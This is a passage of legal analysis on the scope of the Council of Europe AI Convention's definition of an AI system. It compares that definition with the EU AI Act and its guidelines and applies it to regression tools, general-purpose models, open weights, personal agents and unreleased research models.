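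It is less clear whether the Commission would accept the predictive version as AI. Its guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could put regression itself outside the AI Act, or only tools for speeding up such calculations. The Commission's examples favour the second reading, since they include machine learning that speeds up weather simulations and helps to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. But its reasoning fits the first better. The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but finds that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of use as a sign of this.

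The guidelines also exclude any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Their examples are harmless, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. Taken literally, the exclusion depends on how well a system performs, not on how it works. An elaborate neural network that predicted fraud no better than a simple average would fall outside the AI Act, and people would lose protection because it performed poorly.

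### Whether the guidelines narrow the treaty

Under the Explanatory Report, a Party may specify the definition in domestic law only "without limiting its scope". It may list examples or explain how to treat difficult cases, but it may not remove systems that Article 2 covers. The Commission's guidelines seem to remove some, because they exclude systems that the Commission itself says can infer.

Applying the Commission's criteria of long use and simple performance to the treaty would arguably narrow its scope, because Article 2 does not include them. Article 2 requires a system to infer, but sets no minimum for how complex, new or accurate the system must be.

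The Explanatory Report doesn't supply those criteria either. Recital 12 of the AI Act distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. A reader can take these as two separate exclusions and put old statistical methods under the first. Paragraph 24 of the Explanatory Report combines them by describing simpler traditional software as software based on human rules, a category that doesn't include a regression that learned its weights from data.

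The exclusions also matter most where people's rights are at stake. Excluding a system from the definition changes how the AI Act treats it only if the system would otherwise face a ban, the rules for high-risk uses or a transparency duty. The Act would impose no duties for a program that averages temperatures, even if the program counted as AI. But regression may well be used to calculate a credit score or rank benefit claimants.

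The opposing argument is that the guidelines do not limit the AI Act's definition, because they are not binding and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions, and the Court interprets EU legislation consistently with them where it can. Once the Convention is in force, that would be a reason to read the AI Act's definition broadly. One could also argue that "infers" has no precise lower limit, so the Commission is clarifying the term, as the drafters allowed. This argument is weaker for systems that the Commission accepts can infer.

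A more practical defence is that the Convention requires protection but not any particular statute. Data protection and equality law apply to a regression that ranks claimants even if the AI Act does not. If those laws provide everything the Convention requires, the EU complies despite the AI Act's narrower definition.

That defence probably works for many systems, but someone would have to check it for each duty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but helps less when a caseworker sees a score and then makes the final decision. The Convention's duties on information and remedies also cover decisions substantially based on a system's output.

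Article 27(2) of the Convention gives the EU limited help. It lets Parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with each other, but there are no such Parties at present because only the Union is joining, not its member states. If member states did join, they would still have to respect the Convention's object and purpose and apply it fully towards other Parties.

If the guidelines exclude regression itself, they narrow the scope, and the EU would need other laws to cover the excluded systems. If they exclude only tools that speed up calculations, most of the conflict disappears, because such tools rarely affect anyone's rights. The Commission could settle much of the question of what is excluded by rewriting one sentence.

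### Changes in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but probably left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, describes the changes as keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them "more cosmetic than real". The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers adopted it on 8 July, with entry into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from a Slovenian regulator. Among other changes, it postponed the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

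The guidelines are easier to change than the Act. The European Commission promised in its announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, to update them as new questions and uses arise. The July 2025 version, hosted by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, contains the ambiguous sentence on regression. A revision could widen or narrow the gap with the Convention without a vote in Parliament.

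## How far the definition reaches over general-purpose and future systems

Article 2 defines an AI system but not an AI model, and the Convention never mentions general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act defines both a general-purpose AI model, which can competently do many distinct tasks and be built into many products, and a general-purpose AI system, which runs on such a model. Companies that supply these models have duties under the Act, and these became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

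In *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, the legal scholar Parona (2025) mentions this difference in half a sentence and otherwise finds the two laws similarly neutral about technology. The Convention is not yet in force, so no court has had to decide whether it covers general-purpose models. For now, any answer is an inference from the treaty text and its commentary.

### Models and systems

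The OECD memorandum treats a model as the core component that a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. A model may be a neural network, a decision tree or a set of human-written rules. A system contains one or more models, plus whatever it needs to receive input and deliver output. ChatGPT, for example, is a system. In early 2023 it included the model GPT-3.5, the website, the stored conversations and the safety filters.

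Lawyers do not agree on where an AI model ends and an AI system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of the model definitions describe a model only by its relation to a system. Most of the regulatory definitions derive from OECD texts, and they conclude that the OECD's successive revisions made the ambiguity worse. They propose defining a neural-network model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles input and output.

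The boundary between model and system can decide who has to fix a problem. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly because of how OpenAI had collected the data used to train GPT-3.5. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the system but may have left the disputed data embedded in the model. If the Convention covered only finished systems, a Party could also accept a change to the system alone and still comply.

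### The lifecycle argument

The Convention can cover models without defining them, because its duties apply to activities within the lifecycle of AI systems. Paragraph 15 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report gives eight examples of such activities, one of which is the development of systems, "including model building and/or fine-tuning existing models for specific tasks". The drafters meant to cover everything from design to retirement, "no matter which actor is involved", and under paragraph 14 the word "within" should not limit the concept.

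A bank may offer customers a chatbot that runs on another company's model. Training that model is then part of the chatbot's lifecycle, even if the model's developer has never heard of the bank.

This argument doesn't obviously work for a model that nobody builds into a system, because a "lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" seems to require a system. Recital 97 of the AI Act states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. The Act and the Convention both take their definitions from the OECD, so "system" is unlikely to have a much wider meaning in the Convention. The passage about model building is in the commentary, which cannot extend the treaty.

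One reply is that the lifecycle begins with planning and design, so it must include some work done before a system exists. A developer who trains a model for future products is arguably at that stage, even if those products never appear.

A more practical reply is that developers cannot test a language model without software that feeds it text and collects its answers. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, a model with such an interface is already a system, so nearly every model would be part of a system by the time anyone knew what it could do. That would leave little difference between models and systems under the AI Act, but it would not affect the Convention, which does not use that distinction.

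The Convention's duties are probably harder to apply to general-purpose AI than its definition is. Article 16 requires risk measures to take account of a system's "context and intended use". The developer of a language model cannot list everything people will do with it, whereas the developer of a fraud score can work out who loses money when the score is wrong. Article 16(4), on bans and moratoria, likewise concerns "certain uses" of AI systems rather than their capabilities.

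A Party could require the model's developer to test for broad risks, such as discriminatory answers, and each organisation that builds a product on the model to assess its own use. Article 16 doesn't specify who must test what, but it partly supports this division because it requires Parties to apply risk measures repeatedly throughout the lifecycle and, where appropriate, to require new tests after significant changes.

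The AI Act's rules on models fill part of this gap in the EU. The EU's declaration on private actors, reproduced in the Treaty Database, mentions companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them. It does not mention models, but it names the whole AI Act, which includes the rules on models, as the means of applying the Convention. A Party without such rules would depend much more on the lifecycle argument.

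### A chatbot and a set of downloadable weights

A general-purpose chatbot clearly meets the definition, as other text generators do. It is less obvious whether Article 3 covers it, because the same chatbot can suggest a recipe or tell an asylum seeker the wrong deadline for an appeal. Article 3 requires only potential interference, so developing and supplying the chatbot probably falls within the treaty even if most conversations are harmless. A Party could then apply light measures to ordinary use and stricter ones where a court or immigration office uses the chatbot. Article 15(2) would also require the Party to try to ensure, where appropriate, that people know they are not talking to a human.

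Downloadable weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, are harder to classify. A developer that publishes them lets anyone run or modify the model, as the French company Mistral did with its Large 4 model in October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A file of weights doesn't receive input or produce output until someone loads it into other software, so on a strict reading of the definition it is not an AI system.

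Once a hospital downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model and uses it to sort referrals, the hospital has an AI system. The hospital's fine-tuning is one of the activities that paragraph 15 lists, and the original training is arguably part of the same lifecycle.

It is unclear whether the definition covers a model between the publication of its weights and the first product built on it. A developer might argue that it has supplied a component, not a system, and that it cannot assess uses it will never learn about. But developers usually can't recall weights once people have copied them, so a duty that began with the first product would come too late to affect the decision to publish. The Convention's purpose therefore favours including publication, although its wording does not require it. The AI Act's model rules apply to Mistral either way, with some exemptions for open-source models.

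### An agent with access to a user's accounts

In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts its user connects.

Article 2 easily covers an AI agent that makes purchases. The agent's outputs include decisions, and its purchases affect the physical world when the goods are delivered. The article's second sentence also allows for highly autonomous systems.

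It is harder to say whose activity a Party should regulate. Suppose someone advertising for a flatmate tells an agent built by OpenAI to discard replies from people with foreign surnames. The AI Act's duties on users of AI systems don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Article 3 of the Convention refers to "private actors" without this exception, so a Party would arguably have to address the risk, though it could rely on its ordinary discrimination law.

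People who receive an agent's emails may also be protected. Article 15(2) concerns "persons interacting with artificial intelligence systems", which could include someone who answers an agent's message believing that a human wrote it. The duty is soft, since a Party need only "seek to ensure" notification "as appropriate for the context".

### An unreleased model and the research exemption

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. A laboratory that keeps such a model for its own research can point to Article 3(3). The article exempts research and development "regarding artificial intelligence systems" not yet made available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

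Exempt research should still comply with human rights law, domestic law and recognised professional standards, according to paragraph 33 of the Explanatory Report. Under paragraph 34, once developers make systems available, those systems should in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A laboratory that plans to release its model therefore has a reason to document its design and development choices from the start.

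The exemption covers research "regarding" AI systems, which includes measuring how well a model proves theorems. It arguably does not cover using the model to prove them, because that is research regarding mathematics. This hardly matters for theorems, since a mistaken proof is very unlikely to interfere with anyone's rights and the work would fall outside Article 3(1) anyway.

It matters more if the laboratory uses the model to design and train its successor. Work on the successor is plainly research regarding an AI system. Whether the older model is also exempt depends on whether a laboratory makes a system "available for use" when it gives its own staff access. The treaty does not specify to whom a system must be available. Paragraph 15 lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a stage before deployment, which suggests handing the system to someone else and so supports exempting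 the older model. But employees who rely on a model every day are using it in the ordinary sense of the word.

If the laboratory's reading is right, the Convention will be of limited help to anyone worried about powerful models inside laboratories, because it would apply only where "testing or similar activities" have the potential to interfere with rights or democracy. Testing a model's hacking skills on a working hospital network would meet that condition, but testing them on an isolated copy probably would not. It is less certain whether training would meet it, because collecting personal data for training can intrude on privacy without resembling a test.

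Article 3(3) leaves in place the duty in Article 25(2) to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks, including those that arise "in research contexts". That duty could lead one government to warn another about an unreleased model, but it would not oblige the laboratory developing it to tell its own government anything.

The Convention's exemption does not fully match the AI Act's exemption for systems "used exclusively for research and development", although the European Commission treats the two as equivalent. The AI Act permanently exempts a system built and put into service only for scientific research, whereas the Convention's exemption ends when the system becomes available for use. A program that a university has offered its scientists for years could therefore be outside the Act but inside the Convention, if its use could affect people's rights.

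### Whether the wording will last

Paragraph 24 of the Explanatory Report describes the definition as flexible enough "to stay valid despite future technological developments". *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (Hernández Ramos, 2025) describes the definition's aim the same way. As chair of the CAI, Hernández Ramos is well placed to explain what the drafters intended, but is not a neutral judge of whether they succeeded.

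Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the definition "has been considered relatively wide and meant to keep up" with technology. The main source cited is a 2022 article about the proposed AI Act, published before the current wording existed, so it is weak evidence about the Convention. Stoyanova's account of the treaty's origins is more useful. The committee that studied the treaty's feasibility proposed a framework convention as one option. A general definition fits two of the reasons it gave in favor of that option, that detailed legal obligations for AI could be premature and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

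The wording supports the drafters' claim fairly well. It names no technique, so it would not need to change if another technique replaced neural networks. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did list techniques, but the list was dropped before the Act was adopted. The references to implicit objectives, content and varying autonomy also leave room for new kinds of system. The OECD adopted this wording in 2023, and it easily covers the AI agents of 2026.

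In 2023 the ICC complained that the definition in the July draft was too broad. The later requirement that a system infer how to produce its outputs answers much of that complaint. Sun and colleagues have the opposite concern, that laws assign duties over models without saying clearly what a model is. Their criticism is of AI regulation in general and applies less directly to the Convention, which assigns no separate duties to model developers. It does apply to the lifecycle argument, which relies on "model building" in a commentary that never defines a model.

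The definition suits groups of agents less well. Suppose thousands of residents each ask a personal agent to comment on a city's housing plan, and the agents copy one another's arguments until officials can no longer tell what residents think. Together the agents have damaged the kind of public debate that Article 5(2) protects, even though no single agent has done much harm.

If one company ran all the agents, a Party could treat them as a single system, because Article 2 sets no limit on a system's size. If they belonged to different people and came from different companies, nobody would have designed the group, so there would be no design stage at which to assess its risks. The Convention partly addresses this problem, because Article 3 refers to AI systems in the plural and, under paragraph 18 of the Explanatory Report, Parties should consider the broader context, including "societal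 impacts". A government could rely on both texts to set rules for the consultation itself, such as checking that each comment comes from a resident.

Dependence on the OECD creates a different risk. The OECD revised its definition four and a half years after first adopting it and may do so again. Article 2 copies the 2023 wording rather than referring to the OECD's current definition, so the treaty would stay the same. If the EU then changed the AI Act to follow the OECD, the Act's definition would differ from the treaty's, weakening the harmonisation that the drafters gave as a reason for borrowing the text. Automatic updates would have been worse in one respect, because they would have let the OECD change the obligations of Parties that are not among its members, such as Ukraine if it ratifies.

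### How the Parties can update it

The final text omits the July 2023 draft's sentence on interpreting the definition as technology develops, but Article 23 partly makes up for this. It allows the Conference of the Parties to make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application" of the whole Convention, including the definition in Article 2. It also provides for the Parties to exchange information on significant technological developments and to consider amending or supplementing the treaty.

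The Conference could settle several of the doubtful cases through recommendations. It might advise that publishing a model's weights counts as making a system available, or that giving staff access to an unreleased model ends the research exemption. Recommendations do not bind the Parties. But under the general law of treaties, courts must take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, and a recommendation that every Party supported could be evidence of such an agreement. Stoyanova expects the Conference's work to help with interpretation and argues that the AI Act may also guide it. For general-purpose models, the Act could support either reading, since it regulates them but also distinguishes them from systems.

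The Conference cannot meet until the Convention enters into force, and it then has twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. Only Parties that have ratified can help draft those rules, and Hernández Ramos expects this restriction to encourage further ratifications. Early members would therefore help decide how easily the Conference can adopt a recommendation on Article 2.

If a future technology did not "infer" in any reasonable sense, interpretation could not bring it within the definition, and the Parties would have to amend Article 2 to cover it. Under Article 28, a Party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers (the Council of Europe's decision-making body) can propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion and the Committee may approve the text, which takes effect thirty days after every Party has accepted it. A single government could therefore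 block a change indefinitely, and amendment will become harder as more countries join.

A group of countries that wanted to move faster could instead negotiate a protocol on general-purpose models, which would bind only those that ratified it. The preamble allows such "further instruments to address specific issues". A single Party could also include models in its own law immediately, because Article 22 permits wider protection than the Convention requires.
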